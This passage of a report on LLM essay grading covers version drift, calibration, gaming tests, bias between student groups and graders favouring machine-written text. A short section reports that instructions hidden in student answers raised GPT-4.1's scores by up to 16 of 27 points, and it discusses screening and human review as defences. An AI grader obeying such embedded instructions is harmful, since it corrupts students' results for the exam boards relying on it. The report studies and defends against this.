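| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

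Newer versions were not consistently harsher or more lenient. If a board had used Sonnet 4.5 one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next, equally good essays would have scored 133 points lower the second year, about three quarters of a standard deviation.

Agreement with human raters, measured by QWK, clearly changed in four of the five cases. This refuted Sunkavalli's prediction that the updates would alter severity but not agreement. Agreement figures can therefore reveal many updates, but not whether scores went up or down. Sonnet 4 became unavailable midway through the study, so it never scored the English essays.

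All the models ran on one hosting platform, so hosting changes may have contributed to the shifts. An unannounced update is harder to trace. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, mentions research by Pack and colleagues in which the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores fell between two dates.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ruled out hidden updates by using fixed copies of open-weight models. The models scored research proposals in machine learning, and the two researchers distinguish three kinds of change:

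- **The average moves.** Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. In such a case, the board can calibrate the new scores.
- **The order changes.** Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No single correction can repair this, so the board has to keep the old version or rescore everything with the new one.
- **The scores stop distinguishing between answers.** Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed from one proposal to the next. The board should not use such a version.

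A board that looked only at the average would have seen Mistral's grading become 0.45 standard deviations more lenient and might have tried to correct for it. Zhang and Yang therefore check first whether the scores still vary, then whether the ranking has changed, and then whether the average has shifted. They set their thresholds after seeing some of the data, and results for essays may differ from those for research proposals.

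### Calibrating with anchor answers

To calibrate a grader, the board has it score anchor answers and compares the results with the human scores. The simplest correction subtracts the average difference from every machine score. A linear correction can also stretch the scale if the machine's scores are bunched. An equipercentile correction matches ranks, so a machine score at the 80th percentile becomes the human score at the 80th percentile.

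Sunkavalli tested these methods on ENEM essays that had not served as anchors. These tests were not part of the pre-registered plan.

| Correction | Anchor answers | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Linear | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

Most of the benefit came from the first ten anchors. The equipercentile method did worse because it has to estimate many points on the scale from only 100 answers. None of the methods could remove a model's disagreement with the human raters about particular essays.

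This limit matters most at a cut score. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under human scoring but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. Subtracting the average difference, estimated from 100 anchors, reduced these false fails to 10%. But false passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the tested models should decide alone who passes, even after calibration.

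Human raters also disagree on some decisions. On one of the English essay questions, one trained rater failed 4% of the essays that the other passed. The uncalibrated models wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of 66%.

A board needs more anchors to detect a small bias than a large one. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* calculates the smallest sample that shows whether a model is too severe or too lenient on average. For most combinations of model, prompt and criterion, 5 to 10 essays were enough. With a short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored American essays 0.39 points too low on a six-point scale, and detecting this took 20 essays. With the full rubric, the bias was only 0.05 points and took up to 1,460 essays to detect, though a board could usually ignore a bias that small.

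These figures are minimums. If a bias is only just detectable at a given sample size, a board that takes one sample of that size has about an even chance of finding it. For an 80% chance, it needs about twice as many answers. To correct for a grader that is too severe, the board also needs to know how large the bias is, not just that it exists.

As in Estonia, a correction for one exam may not suit another. The severity of individual models changed by as much as 0.84 standard deviations between the Portuguese and English essays. The anchors also have to resemble the answers the grader will score. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on Zhang and Yang's 48 anchors, but 0.73 stricter on the larger set of proposals.

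### Monitoring the grader during use

After calibration, the board can have the grader rescore a fixed set of anchors before, during and after live scoring, and whenever the supplier announces a change. Sunkavalli used twelve fixed essays to check that the models stayed the same during the study. The set can be small because the essays are the same each time, so differences in their quality don't affect the comparison.

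With 20 anchors, a simple comparison of old and new scores detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of comparisons. The exception was the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions. With 20 anchors, the measured shift is typically off by 11 to 23 points, depending on the models, so the comparison can easily miss a real shift of 19 points. With 100 anchors, this error is less than half as large, and the comparison detected the Opus shift 99% of the time. A board should therefore decide the smallest shift that would matter for its results and choose the number of anchors accordingly.

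Frequent checks also produce false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a weekly check will raise two or three a year even if nothing has changed. The board can respond to an alarm by scoring a larger set of anchors before it recalibrates.

If the larger set confirms the change, the board has to calibrate the new version separately before combining or comparing its scores with the old version's. In Sunkavalli's simulation, calibrating with 100 anchors removed, on average, the false 133-point decline between the two Sonnet versions, and 95% of calibrations left an error of at most 13 points.

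## Testing what the grader rewards and whether it can be gamed

A stable, well-calibrated grader can still reward the wrong thing. In ASAP 2.0, a large set of American school essays, human scores correlate with word count at 0.71, according to *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*. A program that only counted words would therefore meet the usual requirement of a 0.70 correlation with human raters. Length, vocabulary and correct spelling usually go together with good ideas, so agreement figures can't show which of them a grader rewards. But a student can pad an essay to make it longer without improving its ideas.

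An exam board can test what a grader rewards by changing one feature of an answer, leaving the rest alone and comparing the two scores. Repeating a paragraph, for example, should not raise the score of a history essay. The board also needs to include changes that should lower the score, such as removing the evidence for a claim, because otherwise a grader that gave every answer the same score would pass.

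### Nonsense essays and the older engines

The best-known experiment of this kind tested scoring engines on meaningless essays. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a program that Perelman and three students wrote in four weeks in 2014. It turned one to three keywords into an essay of fluent nonsense, with sentences such as "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." All four scoring engines they could access gave such essays high scores.

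Perelman submitted 38 of them to a practice website for the GRE, an American graduate admission test, where ETS's e-rater engine scored them. Every essay received at least 4 out of 6, and 16 received a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the 1,000-word limit. E-rater scored vocabulary partly by word length and rarity, and development by the number and length of an essay's sections, so long essays full of rare words did well on both.

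ETS responded with a filter for these essays. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor reported that software could flag them without any adverse effect on a large set of genuine essays, and added that this was only one way of gaming an engine. Perelman objects that students couldn't run his Babel program in an exam hall, but any of them can memorise rare words and pad sentences. He also points out that the updated engine still gave the flagged essays moderate to high scores.

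The experiment shows that e-rater could give top scores to meaningless essays. It is weaker evidence of how much a real student could gain. In an earlier ETS study, replacing 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones raised scores only modestly, though a determined student could replace more.

Graders built on neural networks can still be gamed. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) tested a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, and found that duplicating text raised its scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

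### An LLM-based grader under the same kind of test

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, repeated the duplication test on a newer system and got the opposite result. Their system scores a situational judgment test, in which students read or watch a scenario, such as two friends clashing over a group project, and write how they would respond. The test measures skills such as collaboration and problem-solving, so spelling and style should not count.

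The system uses LLMs from the GPT-5 family to judge whether an answer shows particular behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve the conflict. A regression model then weights these judgements to predict the score a human rater would give, from 1 to 5. The researchers built it from 26,571 human-scored answers and report that it performs about as well as the raters.

The experiment used 545 answers to 30 questions, with scores spread evenly over the scale. Each answer was altered in several ways and scored again. The effect size in the table is Cohen's *d*, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

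| Change to the answer | Average score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Added sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Added retelling of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Added stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| 30% of characters altered | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 40% of characters altered | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Rewritten at a grade 3 reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
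| Rewritten at a grade 13 reading level | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Padding answers by retelling the scenario made them 77% longer but did not change the average score. The system also handled random typing errors until the text was barely legible to a person. This was a harsher test than real spelling mistakes, which follow patterns and are easier to decipher.

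Adding the stock sentence raised scores by an average of 0.17 points. It promised a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental" approach, the sort of phrase that students memorise for such tests. The gain was probably larger for weak answers, because the spread of scores shrank more than with any other addition. The researchers tried only one such sentence, and a student could memorise several.

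Reading level mattered a little more than their summary suggests. They correctly call its influence very small or negligible between versions up to about six school grades apart, but the average rose by 0.33 points from the simplest version to the most complex. Style may not account for all of the rise. The simplest versions were about a fifth shorter than the originals and may have lost content. Altering 10% of the characters also raised the average by 0.10, so differences of that size may be chance. A board that repeats the experiment should also rescore the unaltered answers to see how much scores vary when nothing has changed.

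Off-topic answers lost the most points, as they should. But the lowest possible score went to only 35% of answers paired with a question on a different skill, and to only 13% of answers paired with another question on the same skill. Walsh and Ivan therefore recommend flagging unusual answers separately, as ETS does.

This system's scores depend much more on what an answer means than e-rater's did in 2014. But it is a single system for a low-stakes test with answers of about 54 words, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test. Not all other LLMs resist padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes an experiment in which LLMs compared pairs of general answers, not student essays. Three models tended to prefer the version with added filler, while Claude slightly preferred the one without it.

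### When the instruction to ignore style fails

Walsh and Ivan used LLMs to detect specific behaviours. In most trials of LLM grading, the model gives an overall judgement instead, and style can affect that judgement a great deal. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 model answers, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one with informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open-weight models scored the originals and the altered versions from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions not to penalise grammar, style or informal English.

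| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, the same changes barely lowered scores. The only statistically significant exception was Qwen's penalty of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. A model can check that *x* = 4 however the student puts it, but an essay has no such fixed answer, and its wording can affect the argument, as when slang makes a claim vaguer. The researchers designed the versions to have the same content but did not have people score them, so some of the deductions on essays may have been deserved. They also used only a few essays, all of which they wrote themselves.

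The two studies used different models, tasks and scoring methods, so they can't show why one grader ignored style and the others did not. They do show that a board can't rely on a prompt instruction to ignore style, and has to test the grader by altering its own students' answers and measuring how the scores change. Any effect of style on scores also matters for fairness, because style often reflects a student's background.

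### Human raters reward neat prose too

Defenders of machine scoring can reply that people have the same weaknesses. Walsh and Ivan cite an earlier experiment in which trained raters gave very different scores to texts with and without spelling errors. Human scores can also follow essay length more closely than an LLM's do. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* compares how closely human scores and Llama 3.1 70B's scores follow length on three sets of essays.

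| Set of essays | Correlation of length with human scores | Correlation of length with LLM scores |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, American school students | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS, learners of English | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE, learners of English | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The first row does not establish the researchers' conclusion that the model avoids a human tendency to confuse length with quality. Longer essays may be better, in which case the human raters were right. The LLM's scores may also contain more random error, which would weaken their correlation with everything, including length. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026), which examined GPT and Llama models, describes the same difference less favourably. The models gave higher scores than people did to short, underdeveloped essays and lower scores to longer essays with minor errors. The higher scores for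 weak essays may be partly due to scale compression.

A board can use the altered answers to test whether the machine or human raters are fairer on a given feature, which correlations can't show. It gives the answers to its raters as well, with each rater seeing only one version of an answer, and compares their penalty with the machine's. If the raters take off a point for misspellings that the rubric ignores and the machine takes off half a point, the machine is fairer on that feature.

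Even when a human examiner and a machine grader share the same weakness, it is easier to exploit in the machine. A student can't ask an examiner to score fifty drafts of the same essay, but anyone with access to the same model, or a similar one, can find out in an evening which changes raise the score. Perelman used a practice website to discover how much length could raise his score.

### Do LLM graders favour machine-written text?

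Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for the Estonian grade 12 exam and then score them. It gave 19 of them the maximum of 27 points and one 26 points. It gave the students' essays an average of 18.2, and neither of the students' two human raters awarded full marks more than seven times in 764 essays. No human rater scored the machine-written essays, so it is unclear whether GPT-4.1 favoured its own writing or the essays met the rubric's criteria, which the model had received as guidance for writing them.

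People using a rubric can also prefer machine-written essays. In Park and Han (2026), *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, three readers with degrees or studies in Korean language and literature scored 24 essays by LLMs and six by students. The LLM essays averaged 18.35 points more out of 100. Every reader gave all the LLM essays full marks for spelling. The students did best, or tied for best, on creativity and natural phrasing, the criteria on which the readers agreed least. Six student essays are too few for a reliable estimate of the gap, but a rubric that gives many points for correctness will favour machine-written text whoever applies it.

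Most of the evidence that LLMs prefer machine-written text for reasons other than quality comes from outside essay scoring. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had five models choose between human-written and machine-written descriptions of the same products, scientific papers and films. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of trials, depending on the model, compared with 36% for human judges.

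*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found little evidence that a board could avoid the problem by using a grader from a different supplier than the one its students use. In its reanalysis of the choices, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the text's general appeal and the judge's general preference for machine-written text, and the difference could be chance. The study could have missed a self-preference of about three points or less, but the shared preference for machine-written text was at least ten times larger. Other research does find that models favour their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports this in medical and programming tasks, even when models score by a rubric.

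*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with verifiable answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because these were better. Harmful self-preference occurred mainly when the judging model was bad at the task. Essays have no answer key, so a board can't use this method to tell whether a model prefers its own writing because of quality or bias.

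Human raters can provide a baseline for testing whether an LLM grader favours machine-written text. The raters and the LLM score the same mixture of student-written and machine-written essays, and the raters don't know which is which. If the LLM scores the students' essays one point higher than the raters do and the machine-written essays three points higher, it favours machine-written text by two points relative to the raters. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), an education study, used a similar design for feedback on student work. LLMs rated LLM-written feedback higher than human experts did, and rated teaching assistants' feedback lower than the experts did.

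Any such preference matters most where students write unsupervised. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme that prohibits AI-written essays. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that detection software classified as mainly AI-written. The software flagged almost no essays submitted before ChatGPT's release, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the figure.

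The measured quality of the essays rose after 2022, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. An LLM measured quality using weights chosen to match admissions officers' ratings, so a bias toward machine-written prose could account for part of the rise. The officers, by contrast, gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality. They could tell AI-written essays from human ones better than chance, though far from perfectly. After adjustment for other differences between applicants, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission. A university that replaced such readers with an LLM might unintentionally remove this penalty or turn it into a reward.

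Even an unbiased grader can score only the text. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026), a study of English learners, found that newer LLMs improve the content and organisation of students' writing as well as its grammar, which can hide how little a weak writer can do alone. For unsupervised work, an exam board therefore has to decide what help to allow before it addresses bias in the grader.

### Instructions hidden in answers

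In a test by Karjus and colleagues, hidden instructions raised every score GPT-4.1 gave, by up to 16 points out of 27. Older scoring engines could not be manipulated this way. The researchers call their investigation small and unsystematic, and the model had no protection, so the results show that the risk is real but not how often an attempt would succeed against a protected system.

Screening answers before they reach the grader reduces the risk, as does human review. Karjus and colleagues expect that a person would probably notice such text, although they did not test this. If people check a random 10% of answers, they will miss nine out of ten attempts that pass the screening. If a person scores every answer alongside the machine, a large difference between the two scores can also flag an attempt, but only if the threshold is low enough. The average gain in the test was 24% of the scale,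 less than the 30% difference that triggers a third review in Estonia.

### How students and teachers adapt

Perelman predicts that if machines score important writing tests, teachers will have students memorise word lists and inflate their prose. His direct evidence for this is limited. He cites a 1983 account of placement essays at Brooklyn College, in which a whole batch used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The students had evidently prepared a formula, but their readers were human, so this kind of coaching also happens without machine scoring. People did notice the formula, though, and Perelman thinks a scoring engine would have rewarded it.

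Perelman also cites ETS researchers who found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. They suggested that coaching schools might be teaching students to memorise long passages, which human raters would mark down as somewhat off topic but e-rater would score highly for grammar and structure. They had not tested this explanation, and Perelman mentions another possible one, that e-rater misses many errors with articles such as "the".

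Neither case compares teaching before and after a test switched to machine scoring, and both predate LLM graders. Padding and rare words may raise scores less with an LLM than they did with e-rater. If the experiments with altered answers are a guide, teaching is more likely to target stock phrases, a formal tone and prose that resembles a chatbot's, though this too is a prediction.

An exam board can check whether students are gaming the grader in its own exams. Each year it can have people score a random sample of essays without seeing the machine's scores, and record how long the essays are and how often the same phrases recur. If the machine's scores rise from year to year but the human scores do not, and neither the grader nor the human standard has changed, students have probably learned to write for the machine.

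Changing the task may help more than changing the grader. Karjus and colleagues suggest adding a short section in which students justify their argument or use of sources, an oral defence, or more personal writing with fewer format rules. They have not tried these, and an oral defence for a whole year group would use up much of the examiners' time that automated scoring is meant to save.

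## Testing for bias between groups of students

A grader that takes points off for non-native phrasing lowers some students' scores much more than others'. In a history exam, this would be subgroup bias, a difference in scores between groups that does not reflect a difference in the skill the test should measure. In an English exam, the same deduction may be correct because idiomatic phrasing is part of the skill. An exam board therefore has to decide what a test measures before it can call a difference between groups a bias.

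### Why overall agreement hides bias

Suppose a machine gives 90% of students exactly the score they deserve on a six-point scale. The other 10% are the students from one minority group, and each gets one point too few. The average error is only 0.1 points. If deserved scores in both groups have the same average and a standard deviation of one point, the QWK is 0.95, well above the usual acceptance thresholds. Yet if a third of the minority students deserve exactly the pass mark, that third will wrongly fail.

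A machine that took a point from every student in a group making up a tenth of the total would have the same average error and QWK as one that took a point from a random tenth of all students. Telling the two machines apart requires separate figures for each group.

Those figures are unreliable when a group is small. *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026) uses American school essays from a public collection called PERSUADE 2.0, and Asian students wrote about 4% of them. A sample of 300 anchor answers with the same mix would include about 13 Asian students. If human and machine scores typically differ by 0.7 points on a single essay, the average difference for 13 students is uncertain by about 0.4 points in either direction. Narrowing this to 0.07 points would take about 400 students from the group, and so a random sample of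 more than 9,000 essays.

Many datasets also lack the information needed for the comparison. PERSUADE records students' race and whether they are still learning English, but the public version gives only one human score per essay, so Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026) could not separate the raters' errors from the machine's in *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*. A public collection of essays from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, includes each writer's first language. At least two raters scored each essay, but the published scores show only whether it was low, medium or high.

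### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

Suppose human raters and a machine score the same essays by students from two groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Average machine score | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

**The raw score gap** is the difference between the groups' average scores, which is 0.5 points in the raters' scores and 0.7 in the machine's. The gap alone is not evidence of bias, because it may reflect a real difference in skill, for instance if one group went to worse schools. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* reports such a gap, with ChatGPT giving Black students lower scores than Asian students.

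The gap between machine and human scores is zero for group A and 0.2 points for group B, with the machine scoring lower. The machine may be scoring group B 0.2 points too low, or the raters may be scoring it 0.2 points too high, and the gap alone is not enough to determine which. If both undervalued group B by the same amount, the gap would be zero and this comparison would not detect the bias.

Bias is a gap in scores between groups of students with equal skill, and it is the hardest gap to measure. With a multiple-choice test, analysts can compare students who did equally well on the other questions. Debelak and Ziegler (2026) point out in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* that essays do not consist of separate test items. The board therefore needs another measure of skill, such as coursework or several other essays scored by people who don't know who wrote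 them. If the board used multiple-choice results instead, an accurate essay grader would appear to favour women, who, as Livingston notes, tend to do relatively better on open-ended questions.

Analysts often compare students whose essays received the same human score, but errors in those scores can create a gap even if the grader is perfect. The two raters' scores in PERSUADE correlated at 0.75, so about a quarter of the variation in one rater's scores is error. In the essays Badola and colleagues used for training, white students averaged 3.10 points and Black students 2.58. A Black student with a score of 4 is further above their group's average than a white student with a 4, so the Black student is more likely to have had a generous rater. Because of this regression to the mean, a perfect grader would give the white student about 0.13 points more on average, which an analyst could easily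 mistake for bias against Black students.

### Evidence from students' own essays

In 2024, two researchers at ETS, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang, had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, described their unpublished draft. Neither the human raters nor GPT-4o had information about the students' race. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-4o's average was 2.8 and the raters' was 3.7. GPT-4o scored White, Black and Hispanic students each about 0.9 points lower on average than the raters did. It scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower, at 3.2 compared with 4.3.

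Scale compression may explain part of the extra loss. Asian American students wrote the strongest essays, and GPT-4o gave a 6 to only three essays, while the raters gave a 6 to 732. If GPT-4o's scores rise by only two thirds of a point for every point in the human scores, a group 0.6 points above the human average would be only 0.4 points above the machine's average, as Asian American students were. But compression should also have made GPT-4o more lenient toward groups with low human scores. In the PERSUADE essays that Badola and colleagues used, which come from the same collection, Black and Hispanic students scored lower than white students. If that also holds for these essays, compression can't be the whole explanation, because all three groups lost about the same amount. Johnson and Zhang do not know the cause.

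A board can't assume that another grader will err in the same direction. The Hechinger Report says two older systems, ETS's e-rater and a BERT-based program from a 2021 competition, gave Asian students higher scores than human raters did.

Gayed examined first languages instead of race. He fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, on 480 essays and then had it score 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The model placed a similar share of essays in the same band as the raters for every language, between 75.6% and 79.8%. The results look very different when separated by band.

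| First language | Same band as the raters, all essays | Medium essays only | High essays only |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 76.5% | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| Japanese | 79.1% | 91.9% | 51.6% |

The model moved 48% of Japanese speakers' high-band essays down a band, but only 14% of German speakers'. It still agreed with the raters slightly more often on Japanese speakers' essays overall, because most of them were in the medium band, where lower scores did little to reduce agreement. Within the same band, speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish received higher scores than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The gap was widest among medium essays, at 0.33 points, compared with 0.30 among high essays and 0.21 among low ones.

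The mix of languages in the training essays does not seem to be the cause of the scoring differences between language groups. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost the same number of those essays, 56 and 52, but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

As Gayed says, the gap could be a bias or a real difference that the broad bands hide. The medium band runs from 2.5 to 3.5 points, and the better essays within it may come mostly from European writers. A rough calculation suggests that both play a part. It assumes that skill in each of the two regional groups follows a bell curve that matches the group's shares of low, medium and high essays, and that the human scores have a reliability of 0.85. On those assumptions, the European writers in the medium band would be about 0.15 points better than the East Asian writers, roughly half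 the gap in the model's scores.

Gayed also cites an earlier study of four of these languages, in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 overrated German speakers most. He takes this as preliminary evidence that the effect is not specific to one model. But both studies used the same human scores, so if the original raters were too harsh on German speakers, any accurate model would appear to overrate them.

A trained grader may score small groups less accurately because it has seen few of their essays. Badola and colleagues trained a small language model on 10,875 PERSUADE essays, 47% of them by white students. Its QWK was 0.84 for white students and 0.81 for each of the other groups. The researchers attribute the difference to the training mix, but their figures give little support for this. Hispanic students wrote 28% of the training essays and Asian students 4%, yet the model was about equally accurate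 for both. Its average score was 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations above the raters' in every group. Because the test set had only 98 Asian students, the figure for them is uncertain by about 0.12 in either direction. This range makes it unlikely that the grader gives Asian students an extra loss as large as the one Johnson and Zhang found, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) reports a similar problem in California's science test, which is not meant to measure English skills. Trained automated graders gave high-scoring English learners lower scores than human graders did, which the paper attributes to the small number of such students in the training data. Regression to the mean could again account for part of the gap.

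### Changing the wording or the stated identity

Experiments that alter one feature of an answer avoid the problem of matching students, because they compare two versions of the same answer. Jadhav and colleagues altered answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, and found that non-native phrasing lowered scores mainly in the essays, where the loss was nearly uniform. Because Qwen, one of the two models, gave only whole-number scores, its average loss of 0.90 points out of 10 and the reported effect size together imply that it took exactly one point off 18 of the 20 essays and nothing off the other two. This pattern resembles the opening example, in which every member of the minority lost a point.

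The effect on a group depends on how often its members write in the penalised style. If half of the non-native speakers' essays and a tenth of the native speakers' essays use that style, a penalty of 0.90 points per essay creates a gap of 0.36 points between the groups' average scores.

In other experiments, researchers tell the grader about the student's identity. Hardy asked ChatGPT to score a third-grader's text, describing the student as "White" in one prompt and "Black" in the other. The "White" student received 1 point out of 2 and the "Black" student received none. The feedback mentioned "several" spelling and grammar errors in the first case and "numerous" ones in the second.

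Hardy presents this as an illustration of racial discrimination, but it is one text with one score for each label. LLM scores vary even when the prompt is unchanged. Suppose ChatGPT ignored race and gave this text 1 point in 70% of runs and none in the rest. Two runs would then differ 42% of the time, and the "White" student would score higher in half of those cases. The example is a good reason to run a proper test, but it is almost no evidence of how common or large such a bias is. If race changed the chance of receiving the point from 70% to 50%, a test would need about 93 runs per label to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the result would apply only to that text, so a board would have to repeat the test with many answers.

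Identity labels can also raise scores. In *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), researchers added labels such as "economically disadvantaged" to the essays that a small language model scored. The groups whose scores rose most included students with disabilities, English learners, and Black and Hispanic students. Such increases can also be a bias, because the labels don't measure the quality of an essay.

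Written feedback shows a related effect. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four LLMs comment on 600 essays and varied only the description of the student. Comments for students identified by race, language or disability often contained more praise and less substantive criticism. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects.

### What is known about human raters

Human judgement is not a neutral standard. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that teachers, especially white teachers in the United States, tend to overpraise minority students' work and hold back criticism. They also cite studies linking stereotypes to lower expectations of English learners and students with learning disabilities. These studies mostly concern teachers who know their students, so they provide little evidence about trained raters who score anonymous exam scripts.

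An essay can still contain clues to a student's background when the name is hidden. Badola and colleagues trained a small language model to predict a student's race from an essay. It was right about 52.5% of the time, compared with about 44% for always guessing "white". A human rater may notice the same clues, and some students write directly about their background.

Suppose one in five human raters deducts a point for non-native phrasing, which the rubric doesn't penalize. Answers with such phrasing lose 0.2 points on average, and a board can look for the biased raters and retrain them. If a single LLM grader has the same bias, every such answer loses a full point. But an LLM is much easier to test for bias, because it can score thousands of paired answers overnight, and scoring one version doesn't affect how it scores the other.

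The board can compare human raters and the machine fairly by testing both on the same altered answers. For real answers, it can compare both sets of scores with the same independent measure of skill. If the raters and the machine score a group too low by the same amount, automation does not make the exam less fair.

### Remedies and their costs

At a minimum, a board should report results by group. For each group, the report should give the number of students, the average human and machine scores, the uncertainty of the difference between them, and the share of students whose pass or fail result changes. Gayed recommends such an audit for any live use with students from different language backgrounds. He separated his results by score level because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a single average.

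Most of the cost of testing for bias is human scoring. With 400 students from each of five groups and two raters per essay, a board would need 4,000 human scores. At Croatia's rate of €4.07 per essay, these would cost about €16,300, nearly three times the estimated cost of scoring Estonia's essays by LLM with a 10% human audit. The board would also have to collect and protect sensitive information about students. If it tests five groups on four criteria, it should expect about one false alarm at the usual 5% level. It should therefore confirm a suspicious result on new answers before acting on it.

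Removing names, schools and background labels from the prompt takes almost no effort. It prevents the grader from reacting to a stated identity, as in Hardy's example, but not from penalising a style of writing. Rewriting answers in a neutral style would remove more clues to a student's background, but it could also remove errors that should affect the grade or change what the student meant.

Recalibration works best when the machine's scores are off across the whole scale. In the GPT-4o example, widening the spread of scores around their average by half, then raising that average to match the human one, would lift Asian American students from 3.2 to 4.3, their human average. But the same correction could create a new gap. A group with a human average of 3.3 and a machine average of 2.4 would end up at 3.1.

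A separate correction for each group could remove both gaps, but two students who wrote identical answers would then receive different scores because of their backgrounds. The board would also have to know each student's group. And if the machine was right and the human raters were too generous, the correction would add a bias. Gayed therefore wants researchers to find out whether the gap between language groups is real before anyone corrects it.

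If the grader learns from scored answers, the board can add examples from groups that are rare in its training data, and LLMs can write these cheaply. *BRIDGE the Gap* reports that synthetic answers reduced the bias against high-scoring English learners about as much as additional real answers did, without lowering overall accuracy. Badola and colleagues found that synthetic essays could reduce bias even when the LLM that wrote them had guessed the wrong race for the students it was imitating. The benefit may therefore come from more varied training essays rather than from faithful imitation of any group.

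Synthetic essays can differ a lot from real ones. GPT-4's essays averaged fewer than 290 words in every group, while the students' averaged between 366 and 463. GPT-4 also wrote each essay to fit a requested score, so someone still has to check that the essay deserves that score. The board would then have to test the retrained grader on real students' answers, which again requires enough human-scored answers from each group.

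Human review helps only if the human score can change the result enough to offset the machine's bias. If the final score is the average of one human and one machine score, a one-point machine bias against a student still lowers the student's score by half a point. Under ACT's rules, a one-point difference does not trigger a third reading, so this bias could affect every member of a group without prompting one. Replacing the machine's score with a human one removes the machine's bias completely, but the board then pays for a person to score every affected answer. If a style of writing causes the bias, the board can't limit the review to students with a particular background, because other students may write the same way.

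## Checking that scores mean the same in every language

International surveys compare students who write in different languages. A grader that is harsher in one language than in another can change the ranking of countries, even if it treats all students within each country alike. This problem arises on the largest scale in three surveys. The OECD's PISA tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The IEA, an international research association, runs TIMSS, which tests mathematics and science in grades 4 and 8, and PIRLS, which tests reading in grade 4.

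### One rubric, many teams of raters

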